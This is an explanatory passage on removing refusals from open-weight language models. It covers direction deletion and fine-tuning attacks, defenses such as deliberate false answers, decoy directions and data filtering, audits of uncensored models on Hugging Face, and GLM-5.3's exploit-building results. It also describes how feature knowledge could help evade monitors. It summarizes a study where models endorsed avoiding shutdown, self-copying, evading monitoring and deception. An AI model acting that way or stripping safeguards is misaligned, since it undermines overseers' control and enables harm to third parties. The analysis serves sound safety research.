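The 73% figure for gpt-oss-20b greatly overstates the defense's effect, because the undefended model already made serious errors in 45% of its answers. Half of Qwen3.5 27B's individual answers were flawed, but correct details recurred often enough for an attacker to recover most of the procedures. An expert who checked a sample of the automatic judge's decisions confirmed 86% of the serious errors it had flagged, but also found errors in many answers it had passed. Correcting for the judge's mistakes roughly halved the estimated effect of the defense.

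Additional training on another model's answers weakens the defense further. In Qwen3 14B, it reduced the share of flawed answers from 83% to 30%. The defense also does not help if an undefended copy of the model is already public, so it can protect only a first release.

Fool's Gold needs a different test from other defenses, one that checks whether the edited model's answers are correct. A classifier that checks only for compliance would count nearly every answer as a successful attack, even if most were wrong. For a defense meant to preserve refusal, a false answer is still a failure because the model did not refuse.

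### The cost of deliberate falsehoods

A developer who uses Fool's Gold trains a model to mislead people, which is hard to reconcile with teaching models to be honest. One defense is that the developer can disclose this without defeating the method, since an attacker who knows that many answers are false still has to find out which ones. Russinovich recommends a warning in the model's documentation. But people who download an edited copy from someone else may never see that warning, and nothing in the false answers shows that they are false.

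Some of those people will have legitimate reasons to use an edited model, such as research on a subject that the original refuses to discuss. They would get confident errors where the original would have refused openly. The errors also occur on harmful requests for procedures other than the chemical and biological ones used in training.

Users with no interest in hazardous topics may also be affected. Russinovich tested seven of the models on ordinary laboratory protocols. The share of correct answers fell by an average of 1.0 percentage point in the released models and 2.9 points after refusal removal. In gpt-oss-20b, it fell by 9.8 points after removal. Even before refusal removal, that model gave specific wrong values about 5 points more often than the original.

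A procedure that fails can still be dangerous. In a check of the outputs, 6.9% of those from defended models were judged potentially more hazardous than the correct answer, compared with 1.3% of the naturally flawed outputs from undefended models. Someone could also use the same training method to hide misleading behavior in a model for other purposes. Russinovich has not released a defended model and says that safe deployment would need closer supervision of the false answers.

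### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

The defenses described so far leave the model's knowledge largely in place and are meant to control access to it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) instead filtered text about biological threats out of the data before training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. If a model never learned the material, removing its refusals can't reveal it.

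The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, more than ten times as much as the best existing safeguards added after training could withstand. The researchers found no loss of unrelated abilities. This is a more demanding test than the 100 steps that undid INSEP, but O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model had acquired specialist knowledge, while the INSEP test measured its willingness to answer many kinds of harmful requests.

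The filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it in the prompt, for example from a search tool. The developer must also decide what to exclude before the most expensive part of training, and can't apply filtering to a model that is already trained. Filtering suits hazards that depend on specialist knowledge. A filtered model would still need refusals for harassment and fraud, because it can assist with those using ordinary language skills.

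### Are newer releases more resistant?

Most models that people download have none of these defenses, but ordinary safety training might have become harder to remove. Young tested this by comparing five pairs of older and newer releases on 972 harmful requests that were not used to choose the edits. A separate model judged whether each response was a refusal.

The table shows how many percentage points more often the newer release refused than the older one, before editing and after two kinds of edit. One kind deletes estimated refusal directions, while the other optimizes the weights directly without estimating a direction.

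| Pair | Before editing | After deleting directions | After direct optimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B and Qwen 3.8 27B | +13.1 | +10.7 | +34.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B and Gemma 4 31B | +1.0 | +4.7 | −26.0 |
| OLMo 2 32B and OLMo 3.1 32B | +0.8 | +36.9 | −2.5 |
| Mistral Small, 2024 and 2025 | +17.9 | −1.2 | −0.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3.5 4B | +16.4 | +17.3 | +14.2 |

Newer releases did not consistently resist refusal removal better than their predecessors. The first column matters because a newer model may refuse more after editing only because it refused more before. The newer Mistral Small initially refused 17.9 points more than its predecessor, but it lost that entire lead under both kinds of edit. The two OLMo releases started almost level, and the newer one kept far more of its refusals when Young deleted directions. That advantage disappeared under direct optimization, so a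 developer who tested only the deletion of directions would have overestimated the progress.

Most of these differences are uncertain because Young ran each edit only once on the larger models, and repeated runs on the small pair suggested that chance alone shifts a result by about 9 points. Only OLMo's gain after directions were deleted was clearly larger than this variation under both statistical models that Young tried.

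The result also depended on the choice of test requests. After directions were deleted, the newer Gemma model refused slightly more often overall than the older one. This gain came entirely from 200 requests for malicious code, on which the newer model refused 49.3 percentage points more often. On the other 772 requests, it refused 6.8 points less often.

Even the count of refusals depended on the method. Across 42 edited models, searching for typical refusal phrases gave nearly the same average as the judge, but on individual models the two methods differed by an average of 7 points, in either direction. They also agreed less on edited models than on the originals, so a phrase count that works well on a released model may be misleading after someone edits the model.

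## How widely is refusal removal used, and for what?

People have published thousands of open-weight models with weakened refusals, mostly on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. Individuals and small teams make most of them, but some companies sell access to them. Researchers also use them to test safeguards and measure the downsides of safety training. The added danger from removing refusals depends largely on what the model could already do.

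### Counting modified models

*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) searched Hugging Face for models whose names, tags or descriptions suggested weakened safeguards. By September 2025, the search had found 8,608 repositories, each usually holding one model, from 1,303 accounts. Users had downloaded them at least 43.1 million times, compared with 38.4 million downloads for one popular model, Qwen 2.5 7B. The repositories made up less than half a percent of the models on the site.

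These figures cover more than refusal removal. The search terms included "roleplay", for example, and some of the models had lost their refusals through fine-tuning or merging with other models. Downloads also outnumber users, since one person may download the same model again for each new machine.

*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (Garcia, May and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI security company 10a Labs, counted 12,360 repositories published between January 2024 and early March 2026, using a language model to sort the search results. Only 3,471 contained original modified models. Another 8,164 contained compressed copies that run on ordinary computers, and the rest contained merged models or harmful training data. A count of repositories can therefore be about three times the number of distinct models. The team did not check the sorting against human judgments, so its error rate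 is unknown. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar total of about 11,000 models with a different method that learned from a small set of known examples.

The radio station WYSU (2026) reported that Hugging Face had about 600 models with refusal removed in 2024 and over 6,000 by May 2026, when they outnumbered models modified in other ways. In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, Stokel-Walker (2026) counted more than 6,500 models in July with tags such as "abliterated" and "uncensored". This count is lower than the audits' counts, but it covers only a few tags, so it doesn't show a decline.

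Refusal removal grew faster after November 2025, when a free tool reduced the work to a single command. Before then, making the edit required some knowledge of how transformers work. Garcia and colleagues counted about 89 new original models a month in the 22 months before the tool's release and 338 a month in the four and a half months after. The tool accounted for 54% of new originals in early 2026.

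### Copies and takedowns

Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorized access or generate malicious code. Stokel-Walker points out that a model with its safeguards removed was not necessarily designed for those purposes. The policy does not clearly cover a model that answers everything, which could help an attacker but could equally help a novelist or a security teacher.

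In early October 2026, Hugging Face took down a model that its creator had advertised for offensive hacking. The model was an edited version of GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Other edited models from the same account were still up in November, including another version of GLM-5.3 that, according to its creator, refuses only 7.5% of harmful requests. Hugging Face may have removed the first model more because of its description than its weights, although models that other accounts advertised for cyberattacks remained available. Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it treated the models differently.

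Taking down one repository has little effect if other people have already copied the model. Garcia and colleagues found an average of 2.4 compressed copies for each original, often under different accounts and sometimes on other sites. One of the busiest copying accounts, with 936 compressed models, disappeared from Hugging Face after they collected their data, but they report that copies of those models still circulate.

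Copying is much more concentrated than production. Three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies, while 61% of the people who modified models published only one. Acting against a few large copiers would therefore affect more of the supply than acting against individual producers.

### Applications and paid services

Download counts show little about how people use a model, so Garcia and colleagues also searched GitHub. They found 1,643 applications that use or recommend a modified model. General chatbots made up 37%, while cybersecurity tools and document-processing tools made up 16% each. Sexual role-play and storytelling accounted for 92 applications.

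The researchers classified 25% of the applications as explicitly malicious, meaning built for purposes such as hacking, fraud or writing malware. The other 75% could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. These percentages count published applications and don't measure use, and one popular chatbot may have more users than a hundred abandoned hacking tools. The search also left out private code, and criminals have little reason to publish theirs. The true share of malicious use could therefore be higher or lower.

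New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. Most of this growth came before the one-command removal tool and coincided with software that made modified models easier to install. This suggests that difficulty installing the models had limited their use more than a shortage of them had.

Companies also sell access to modified models. In October 2025, Sokhansanj found only one modified model among 529 on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for hosted models. By early 2026, the service Venice.ai was selling access to several. It had commissioned one of them from an independent developer, and volunteers then made 73 compressed copies of it.

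At the end of August 2026, Abliteration, a start-up in Palo Alto, launched a commercial version of GLM-5.3 edited to remove refusals (Wright, 2026, *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*). Z.ai had announced the original model on August 14 but held back the weights for a planned two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls (Axios, 2026, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*). Z.ai released the weights on Friday, August 28 (Cornelißen, 2026, *GLM-5.3*), and Abliteration launched its version three days later, on Monday.

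A paid service also lets people use models that are too large for their own hardware. The most common modified model in Sokhansanj's audit had about 8 billion parameters and took up 15.8 gigabytes, which fits on a mid-range graphics card. GLM-5.3 needs at least 217 gigabytes of memory, far more than most home computers have.

The company removed the model's refusals by orthogonalization, which means projecting a direction out of the weights. 商傳媒's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「說不說」模型* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, lists offensive cybersecurity, red-teaming and testing AI agents among the model's advertised uses. The service still blocks text about self-harm and the sexual abuse of children, which is possible because the company runs the model on its own computers.

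### Research and security testing

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before someone else does. A model that refuses to write attacks is of limited use for this, even when the tester owns the system. *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026) reports that the cybersecurity expert Alan Woodward worries about the free distribution of edited models but accepts that they help professionals investigate vulnerabilities.

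Edited models are also useful for developing defenses. Muhamed and colleagues had to remove refusals repeatedly to test whether their decoys worked. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) describes a scanner that checks a model's activations for signs of tampering. The researchers tested it on published models with modified safety training, so they did not have to create new ones.

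In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, edited models serve as a control. A model might give worse answers in Korean because it knows less Korean or because safety training has made it too cautious. Its edited copy has nearly the same knowledge of Korean, so comparing the two helps to isolate the effect of safety training. The researchers gave both versions harmless requests that sound sensitive, in English and five other languages. A language model then chose the more helpful answer, without considering safety. They define the cost of safety training in a language as the share of comparisons that the edited version wins, and the extra cost as

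extra cost = cost in that language − cost in English

For example, if the edited version won 50% of comparisons in Korean and 40% in English, the disadvantage would be 10 percentage points larger for Korean speakers.

Across four models with 27 to 72 billion parameters, safety training usually reduced helpfulness more in other languages than in English. This was true even in Chinese, where it had reduced harmful answers by about as much as in English. Mistaken refusals explained most of the lost helpfulness on the hardest set of requests. On the other two sets, the original and edited models refused at similar rates, but the originals often gave less detailed or practical answers, a difference that a count of refusals would not measure.

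Safety training had little downside for Qwen3 in several languages because it had little effect there, which also left the model more willing to answer harmful requests. Refusal removal has side effects of its own, which could differ between languages and weaken the comparison. The researchers therefore also compared the two versions on ordinary tasks in each language.

### Willingness and competence

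Removing refusals makes a model more willing to help with a harmful request, but it doesn't teach the model anything. How much harm someone can do with the answer also depends on whether it is correct.

Sokhansanj tested how often models complied with 50 unsafe requests. Twenty modified models complied at least partly with 80.0% of the requests, compared with 19.2% for five unmodified models. Most of the modified models had no unmodified counterpart in the test, so this is not a strict before-and-after comparison. One of the five unmodified models complied with 39%, which raised their average. The difference is still large, and it did not depend on model size, as some models with 14 billion parameters were as compliant as models with 70 billion.

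Only 2.6% of the modified models' answers were nonsense, and Sokhansanj concludes that attackers can get a model that is both capable and compliant. But coherent answers can still be wrong. In Russinovich's tests, the undefended gpt-oss-20b made serious errors in nearly half of its answers after refusal removal, while Gemma 4 31B rarely did.

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, combine willingness and competence in one estimate:

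effective dangerous capability = compliance rate × accuracy

The compliance rate is measured on open-ended harmful requests about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and accuracy is measured on multiple-choice tests of related knowledge. The toolkit multiplies the compliance rate by accuracy before and after someone removes the safeguards, either by fine-tuning or by deleting the refusal direction. The safety gap is the difference between the two results.

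Suppose removal raises compliance from 10% to 90%. If the model answers 70% of the knowledge questions correctly, its effective dangerous capability (compliance times accuracy) rises from 0.07 to 0.63, a gap of 0.56. If it answers 30% correctly, the gap is 0.24. The same edit therefore adds more danger to a more knowledgeable model. Dombrowski and colleagues tested Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters and found that the gap widened as the models got larger. Small modified models are therefore probably less dangerous than large ones, even though Sokhansanj found that they could comply as readily.

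The estimate is rough. A model with no relevant knowledge would still reach 0.25 if it complied with every request, because guessing on a four-option test scores 25%. Choosing a correct option is also easier than guiding someone through a procedure. Dombrowski and colleagues explain that a direct test would need expert answers to realistic dangerous questions, and publishing those answers could cause harm.

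A developer learns more from even a rough estimate than from testing only the released model, because that test mainly measures how well the model's refusals work. In 2025, Dombrowski and colleagues found no public evidence that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their open models for dangerous capabilities with the safeguards removed.

### What removal added to GLM-5.3

Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work.

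Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, tested GLM-5.3 after its release. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that simple techniques bypassed its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with safeguards. Stokel-Walker reports that in one set of tests, which measured willingness to comply, GLM-5.3 complied with every harmful request once its safety restrictions were removed.

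The competence tests measured whether the model could build an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a security flaw. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) gives the results. GLM-5.3 built complete exploits for known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts, or 12%. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected organizations because of its hacking ability, succeeded in 56. On a second test, which required taking full control of other programs, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4% of tasks, Mythos Preview in 6%, and Z.ai's previous version, GLM-5.2, in none.

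A fully compliant model can still fail, as this one did in 88% of its attempts on the browser flaws. But an attacker can try again, and if each attempt had an independent 12% chance of success, ten attempts would produce at least one working exploit 72% of the time. The real figure is probably lower for difficult flaws and higher for easy ones, because failures are likely to cluster on the difficult ones.

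The comparison with GLM-5.2 shows that most of the new danger came from the model's increased skill. Removing the older model's refusals could have made it more willing to attempt the second test, but would not have taught it how to succeed. Axios attributes the increase in skill partly to practice on cybersecurity tasks during training. Refusal removal then let people use that skill without having to find a prompt that works. This made less difference for GLM-5.3 than it would for a model with strong safeguards, because even the least effective technique in Anthropic's tests worked 64% of the time.

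The same skill is useful for defense. With less than an hour of a researcher's attention over one day, GLM-5.3 found several unknown flaws in a popular browser and combined them into a working attack. A security team could use such results to fix the flaws before attackers exploit them. When Z.ai announced the model, it similarly argued that small security teams and open-source developers should have access to advanced tools.

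According to the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, as summarized in *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026), nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by October 6, more than a month after Z.ai released the weights. This counts against predictions of immediate, visible damage, but it is weak evidence that the model is harmless. An attacker who runs a private copy leaves no usage records with Z.ai, and investigators who find malicious code often can't tell whether a model wrote it, or which one.

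## Should interpretability and editing methods be released with open weights?

Anyone who downloads a model can compute its refusal direction, so a developer usually gains little by keeping the direction secret. But researchers and developers can also publish the finding behind a method, code that implements it, trained tools for reading activations, or a finished model that no longer refuses. Some of these save an expert a few hours, while others let people with no expertise do something they couldn't do before. Defenders need some of them much more than others.

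### What each release adds

An attacker who already has the weights probably gained most from learning that one direction controls refusal, because calculating the direction is simple. Arditi and colleagues published that finding in 2024, so repeating it now gives attackers nothing new. If they had kept it secret, others might soon have found it anyway. Young describes two other research efforts from about the same time, one that extracted directions for concepts such as harmlessness and one that steered refusal in Llama 2 with a difference in means. Secrecy would have hurt defenders more than attackers, since ReFAT, DDO and INSEP all start from the finding.

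Research code mostly lets other people check a result, and a competent programmer could rewrite it from the published equations. A packaged tool that edits a model with one command helps an attacker more, because the attacker no longer needs to understand the equations. But defenders also use such tools. Muhamed and colleagues ran one for 200 trials against each defense they compared on Llama 3 8B, and Young used one for every edit in the comparison of older and newer models. If they had written their own attacks, readers could have wondered whether those attacks were as strong as the ones people actually use.

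A direction is a list of a few thousand numbers, and getting one ready-made normally saves an attacker only a little computing. A file containing the SDA repair can help both defenders and attackers. The repair's change to a weight matrix, λvvᵀW, splits into the factors λv and vᵀW, so anyone who has the file also has the direction v. Han and Takahashi, who designed the repair, acknowledge that publishing such files has dual-use risks.

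A published direction could matter much more for a model protected by decoys. DDO makes attackers estimate the wrong direction, and assumes they don't have the original, unprotected model. Muhamed and colleagues tried to undo it by looking for neurons that respond strongly to the direction an attacker would estimate, then switching them off. This only partly worked, because in the three models they examined, the estimate was almost at right angles to the true refusal direction, so the decoy neurons didn't stand out. An attacker with the true direction could probably find them. A developer who relies on DDO therefore has to withhold the original weights and any direction computed from them, including a repair file like SDA's.

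Feature dictionaries, which are trained sparse autoencoders and similar networks, cost the most to reproduce. Training one advanced type for a model with 9 billion weights can take thousands of GPU-hours, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research for AI safety (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Most university groups could not pay for that for every model they want to audit, so they depend on developers to publish dictionaries, as Google DeepMind did with Gemma Scope 2, a large collection for its Gemma 3 models.

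An attacker gains less from a dictionary, because deleting a direction already removes refusals with a tiny fraction of the effort. But a dictionary could help someone evade a monitor. Attackers who know which features a company watches for signs of misuse can write requests that don't activate them. This risk applies to models that a company runs on its own servers, because someone who runs open weights can leave the monitor off.

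Auditors can also trust a feature dictionary too much. Barez and colleagues imagine a safety team that examines the 1,000 features most relevant to malicious behavior, finds that none of them causes deception, and concludes that the model is safer. A feature with a harmless-looking label could still contribute to deception without the team noticing.

Finished edited weights are at the other extreme. Someone who can only download and run a file gets the full effect of the edit, while an expert gains nothing new. Edited models have a narrower use for defenders, as fixed examples for testing detectors and defenses, and a few would serve that purpose as well as thousands.

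### The argument that removal was already easy

When Arditi and colleagues published their method, it was already well known that fine-tuning could remove the safeguards of an open-weight model. Their method was simpler, since it needed neither training nor examples of harmful answers, and it could edit a 70-billion-parameter model for less than $5 of computing. In their paper, they accepted that publishing it "marginally lowers the bar" but did not think it substantially changed the risks of releasing open weights. They also saw a public benefit in showing policymakers how fragile current safeguards are, since a government that believed refusals were robust might treat a dangerous release as safe.

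The argument about risk is strong for determined attackers. Someone prepared to collect harmful examples and fine-tune a model could already get what they wanted, so the new method only saved them time. The argument is weaker for people with little time or skill. Suppose 10 people would spend a week removing a model's refusals, 100 would spend an evening, and 10,000 would spend five minutes. A method that cuts the work from a week to an evening adds 90 people. A tool that then cuts it from an evening to five minutes saves each person much less time but adds 9,900 people.

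Later events look more like the second step. Muhamed and colleagues describe how community tutorials and then automated tools followed the research finding. The number of new modified models published each month nearly quadrupled after a one-command tool appeared in late 2025, more than a year after the paper. Better open models may also have contributed. Still, packaging the method seems to have widened its use more than discovering it did, although the packaging depended on the discovery.

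If the number of edited models rises fourfold, the danger may rise by less. People who would spend only five minutes editing a model are less likely to be planning serious harm, and many want a model that will write violent fiction or answer medical questions. But a larger supply makes it more likely that someone who wants to cause harm will find an edited copy of the model they need.

Stokel-Walker interviewed Arditi and the maker of a removal tool for the publication Transformer in November 2026. Arditi said he felt "a bit torn", while the toolmaker defended the tool.

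Part of the original argument is also out of date. Arditi and colleagues wrote that the risk of misuse from the models of 2024 might be relatively low, but warned that this could soon change. GLM-5.3, released two years later, can build working exploits for a web browser. Young found that newer releases were not uniformly more resistant to removal, so the published approach did not become obsolete along with the weaker models on which the team first tested it. Researchers who publish a removal method therefore have to consider its effect on future models.

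It is still hard to call the paper a mistake. Other teams were working on similar directions, so someone else would probably have published the finding some months later. That reduces both the harm attributable to the paper and its benefit, because someone else would have warned policymakers too. The argument is weaker for the makers of convenient tools, because they made the method easier to use in a way that a published equation did not.

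### Openness with exceptions

Barez and colleagues argue against restricting interpretability research for being dual use. They point out that a better understanding of complex systems has often helped both attackers and defenders. Openness lets outsiders check results, repeat experiments and find failures that would otherwise stay hidden. They see dual use as a reason to deploy and evaluate the research carefully.

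The survey nevertheless advises researchers to weigh the potential harm of publishing detailed analyses of safety-critical behavior, and to withhold them "when warranted". The two recommendations are compatible, since a field can be open while some details remain private. But the survey gives no test for when withholding is warranted, so researchers must make that difficult judgment themselves.

Some alignment researchers would decide case by case, weighing how much a result helps safety against how much it helps people build more capable AI. They would share risky results with a few trusted people first and publish low-risk ones widely. They also expect a few decisions to account for most of the consequences. If so, a researcher who has published five minor results without harm has learned little about whether it is safe to publish a major one.

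One could apply the same approach to the misuse of editing methods. A general account of why a defense fails helps everyone designing the next defense, while a working attack on a particular model mainly helps people who want to attack that model, unless its developer can still respond.

Barez and colleagues recommend that researchers work with a model's developer to fix a problem before they publish it, much as security researchers do. Open weights are harder to protect this way than ordinary software. Most software users want the patch a company sends them, but people who want to misuse an open-weight model will keep the old version even after its developer publishes a corrected one. Private disclosure can therefore protect the next release and any copies whose owners choose to update, but not the copies that attackers already have.

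A delay is most useful when a developer is about to release a new model with the same weakness. Hardening a model with a method such as DDO can be quick, but the developer also needs time to test the result. Once the new model is out, there is much less reason to keep the details private, and other developers need them.

Keeping a defense's design secret is a weaker strategy. Muhamed and colleagues follow Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography, which holds that a system should stay secure even when the attacker knows everything about it except the key. They assume that the attacker knows about DDO and can adapt to it. The original weights are the key here, since DDO's protection depends on keeping them private. This key is unusually large, and if it leaks, the developer can't issue a new one for the same model.

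### Closing research that could speed up AI

The 2023 online essay *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* argues for eventually keeping some interpretability research private, but because of a different danger. It warns that researchers who understand a model well enough to make it safe may also learn how to make it much more capable. If the field succeeds, the essay expects serious capability improvements before the safety problem is solved. It encourages researchers to keep private any insights that could lead to such improvements, though they could still share them freely within a network of people from several organizations who have promised not to use them to advance capabilities.

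The essay accepts that secrecy slows research. It suggests that interpretability was not yet close to discoveries that would greatly improve capabilities, and that in the meantime it was important to grow the field, which secrecy would hinder. It gives higher priority to keeping direct work on capabilities private.

One commenter replied that people underestimate the downsides of secrecy when they think of interpretability as a search for one great insight. The field also produces software, which improves because thousands of people use it, complain about it and make small changes. The commenter would prefer a future in which capabilities arrived six months earlier but everyone could look inside their models fairly easily. Another pointed out that interpretability had no record of leading to improvements of any kind, so its effect on capabilities was speculative.

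The methods that protect capabilities during safety training partly support the essay's concern. NSPO and OGPSA reduce the alignment tax, which is the capability a model loses in safety training. They advance capabilities in the sense that a developer who uses them gets a more capable model from the same safety training. But the smaller loss also makes safety training easier to adopt, and a developer who keeps the methods private leaves competitors with a stronger reason to do less of it.

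Restricting refusal removal to a private network would do little to keep it secret, because the calculation is simple enough for others to work out themselves. Such a network might protect an insight that takes a large team years to reach.

Barez and colleagues add a more speculative reason for caution. Sufficiently capable models might adapt to interpretability methods that researchers deploy or publish online, and learn to represent information in ways that are harder to analyze. Publishing a method could then make it less reliable even if no human attacker read the paper. A private method might cause the same problem if a developer used it during training, so secrecy alone would not prevent it.

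### What researchers have withheld

Muhamed and colleagues released DDO along with the code they used to attack it. They did not release new models with refusals removed or recipes for fine-tuning safeguards away. They identify three dual-use concerns:

- Their adaptive attack is stronger than earlier versions of refusal removal.
- Their explanation of why defenses fail could help people defeat them.
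- Users might mistake DDO for a complete guarantee, when it only raises the cost of an attack.

On the first point, they argue that the adaptive attack is a natural extension of public methods, and that the value of the defense outweighs the added risk. They probably could not have kept the attack code private without weakening the paper. Testing whether a model withstands refusal removal requires trying to remove its refusals, so the test code can also be used for attacks. Without it, other researchers would have to trust the reported success rates. Withholding the finished models hinders research less, since other teams can apply the same edits themselves.

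Young made nearly the opposite choice. Young produced 46 edited models for release, and 36 are openly available. Young argues that people had already published edited versions of most of the underlying models, so the new ones added little. Publishing the exact weights also helps other researchers repeat the work. When Young rebuilt some of the models from the same stored settings on different hardware, the number of refusals on 100 test requests changed by five to nine, so sharing only the settings would not have reproduced the models exactly.

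Young withheld five of the remaining ten models because the original model's license may forbid redistributing a version with its safety filters removed. The other five are available after automatic approval, which requires an account and shares the user's contact details with Young. These five came from the only original model for which Young found no public version with refusals removed.

These restrictions reflect legal terms more than danger, so the strictest control applies where it does the least for safety. Edited versions of the model with the restrictive license were already public, so withholding five more changed little. The other five were the first of their kind that Young could find, so by Young's argument from availability they added the most. Yet anyone with an account can get them, and Young acknowledges that the approval step records access without limiting it.

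The argument from availability also grows stronger each time someone uses it to justify a release, because each release adds to the edited models already public. The first person to publish an edited version of a model can't claim that one already exists, so a researcher who takes this argument seriously should be most careful with a model that nobody has edited yet. Young argues only that comparable models exist, not that they are equally effective. A more carefully edited model could therefore add some risk even when cruder ones are already public.

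Young kept the models' responses to harmful requests private and released only labels, such as whether a judge had counted each response as a refusal. This seems a good compromise, because other researchers can recalculate the refusal rates and look for inconsistencies without receiving a collection of harmful answers. But they can't easily check whether the judge was right unless they generate the responses again.

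### The steering dilemma

The debate about publication arises partly because developers want a model's behavior to be easy for them to change but hard for attackers to change. Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, defines authorized steerability as how reliably builders and users can get the behavior they intend, such as stopping when told to, and unauthorized steerability as how easily attackers can get behavior the developer has prohibited. In open-weight models, the gap between the two is small.

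Hoscilowicz tested how far a short instruction could shift a model toward or away from unwanted instrumental behavior, meaning behavior that would help a system achieve almost any goal. The 76 test scenarios gave the model opportunities to avoid being shut down, copy itself, evade monitoring or deceive people. One instruction, added to the end of the prompt, encouraged the model to preserve its ability to act and finish its task, while the other required it to be transparent and to accept being overridden. Another language model judged the responses.

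The table shows how often Qwen3 models proposed or endorsed the unwanted behavior. Unlike base models, instruct models are trained to follow instructions, and thinking models also reason at length before they answer.

| Model | With the encouraging instruction | With the restraining instruction | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B base | 65.9% | 23.5% | 42.4 points |
| 4B instruct | 71.8% | 4.2% | 67.6 points |
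| 4B thinking | 81.7% | 9.9% | 71.8 points |
| 30B base | 60.0% | 25.4% | 34.7 points |
| 30B instruct | 81.7% | 2.8% | 78.9 points |
| 30B thinking | 73.2% | 4.2% | 69.0 points |

Instruction tuning made the models easier to steer in both directions. At 30 billion parameters, the instruct model was far better than the base model at following instructions to show restraint, and also more likely to misbehave when told to. Hoscilowicz advises against interpreting differences of a few points, because the test is small and the results may depend on how the instructions are worded, but the differences between the base and instruct models are much larger.

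The experiment used prompts and did not change any weights. It also never set the two instructions against each other, so it can't show whether a developer's instruction would hold if an attacker later contradicted it. On its own servers, a company can give its instructions priority and block users from changing the model. With open weights, an attacker can do anything to the model that the developer can. For example, whether an edit strengthens or deletes the refusal direction depends on one number, which the attacker can also choose.

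To separate the two kinds of steering, the developer would need something the attacker lacks. Hoscilowicz discusses encrypted execution, in which people could run a model on their own computers without being able to read or edit its weights. Homomorphic encryption, which calculates directly with encrypted numbers, makes this possible in principle but is still orders of magnitude too slow for large models. Developers could also release weights in a state where small changes damage the model's general abilities, though Hoscilowicz considers this a deterrent rather than a reliable defense.

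The remaining technical option is to leave the dangerous capability out of the model, as *Deep Ignorance* did by filtering the training data. The model's owner can then steer everything else as before. For capabilities that a developer can't leave out, Hoscilowicz concludes that the only widely used solution is for the developer to keep the weights private and offer access through its own servers.

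This is the strongest case against releasing the weights of a very capable model, and it doesn't depend on whether anyone publishes editing methods. But withholding weights has serious drawbacks. Outside researchers would lose access to the models' internals, and the companies that kept their weights would have more power over how people use AI. Attackers could also still use jailbreaks to misuse a model that runs on a company's servers. Keeping it there mainly stops them from removing the safeguards altogether.

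### Testing a model without its safeguards

A developer can use a tool such as the Safety Gap Toolkit to measure what a model would do without its refusals, and use the result to decide whether to publish the weights. OpenAI did something similar for gpt-oss. According to the model card, the company fine-tuned the larger model to make it as dangerous as it could in biology and cybersecurity, and concluded that the model still didn't reach OpenAI's threshold for high capability.

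Young proposes a minimum standard for measuring refusals in such a test. An auditor should use at least one method that deletes an estimated direction and one that optimizes the weights directly, because a model can resist one and not the other. The auditor should run each method at least twice, take requests from more than one source, and have at least two automatic judges score the answers. The audit should also check how much the edits changed the model's other abilities, since edits that leave it unable to write sensible answers don't show what a capable attacker could achieve.

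People should then check a sample of the answers on which the judges disagree. If a judge is wrong on a share p of those answers, a random sample of n gives an estimate with a margin of error of about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

at the 95% level. With p = 0.1 and n = 100, this is 1.96 × √(0.0009), or about 0.06. So checking 100 disagreements would show whether the error rate was roughly 10%, give or take six points. Young also recommends checking 50 answers on which the judges agree, because two judges can make the same mistake. Young's own study did not include a human check.

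The searches take little computing time by a developer's standards. For models with 22 to 32 billion parameters, the median search took 18 minutes on one GPU when the method deleted directions and 81 minutes when it optimized the weights directly. Repeating each search would roughly double these times. Scoring the answers and testing for fine-tuning attacks, which Young's standard doesn't cover, take additional time.

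If such a test shows that a model is acceptably safe without its refusals, publishing a new way to remove them adds little danger. If the model isn't safe without them, keeping one method private offers poor protection, because fine-tuning and older methods remain available. The developer's decision about releasing the weights therefore matters more than a researcher's decision about publishing the method. But researchers find new methods after models are already public, and some of those models were never tested this way. For those models, a more convenient tool can still increase the number of people who use them for harm.

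Developers also have to decide how much of the test to publish. Governments and customers need to know which safeguards the developer removed, how thoroughly it tried to remove them, and what the model could do afterwards, but they don't need the edited weights or the harmful answers. A company could publish scores and an outline of its method, as Young did with judge labels, and give independent evaluators access to the rest. Without some outside access, a developer could make its model look safe by testing it only with weak attacks.

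### Hosting platforms and people who modify models

Muhamed and colleagues cite draft guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that gives hosting platforms and other distributors responsibilities for monitoring and reducing misuse. A platform can act effectively on edited weights because it stores the file and can test it and count its downloads. It can do far less about a method, which a person can describe in a paragraph on any website. Rules for platforms therefore work best when they apply to finished models. Even then, takedowns are less effective for popular models because people copy them quickly.

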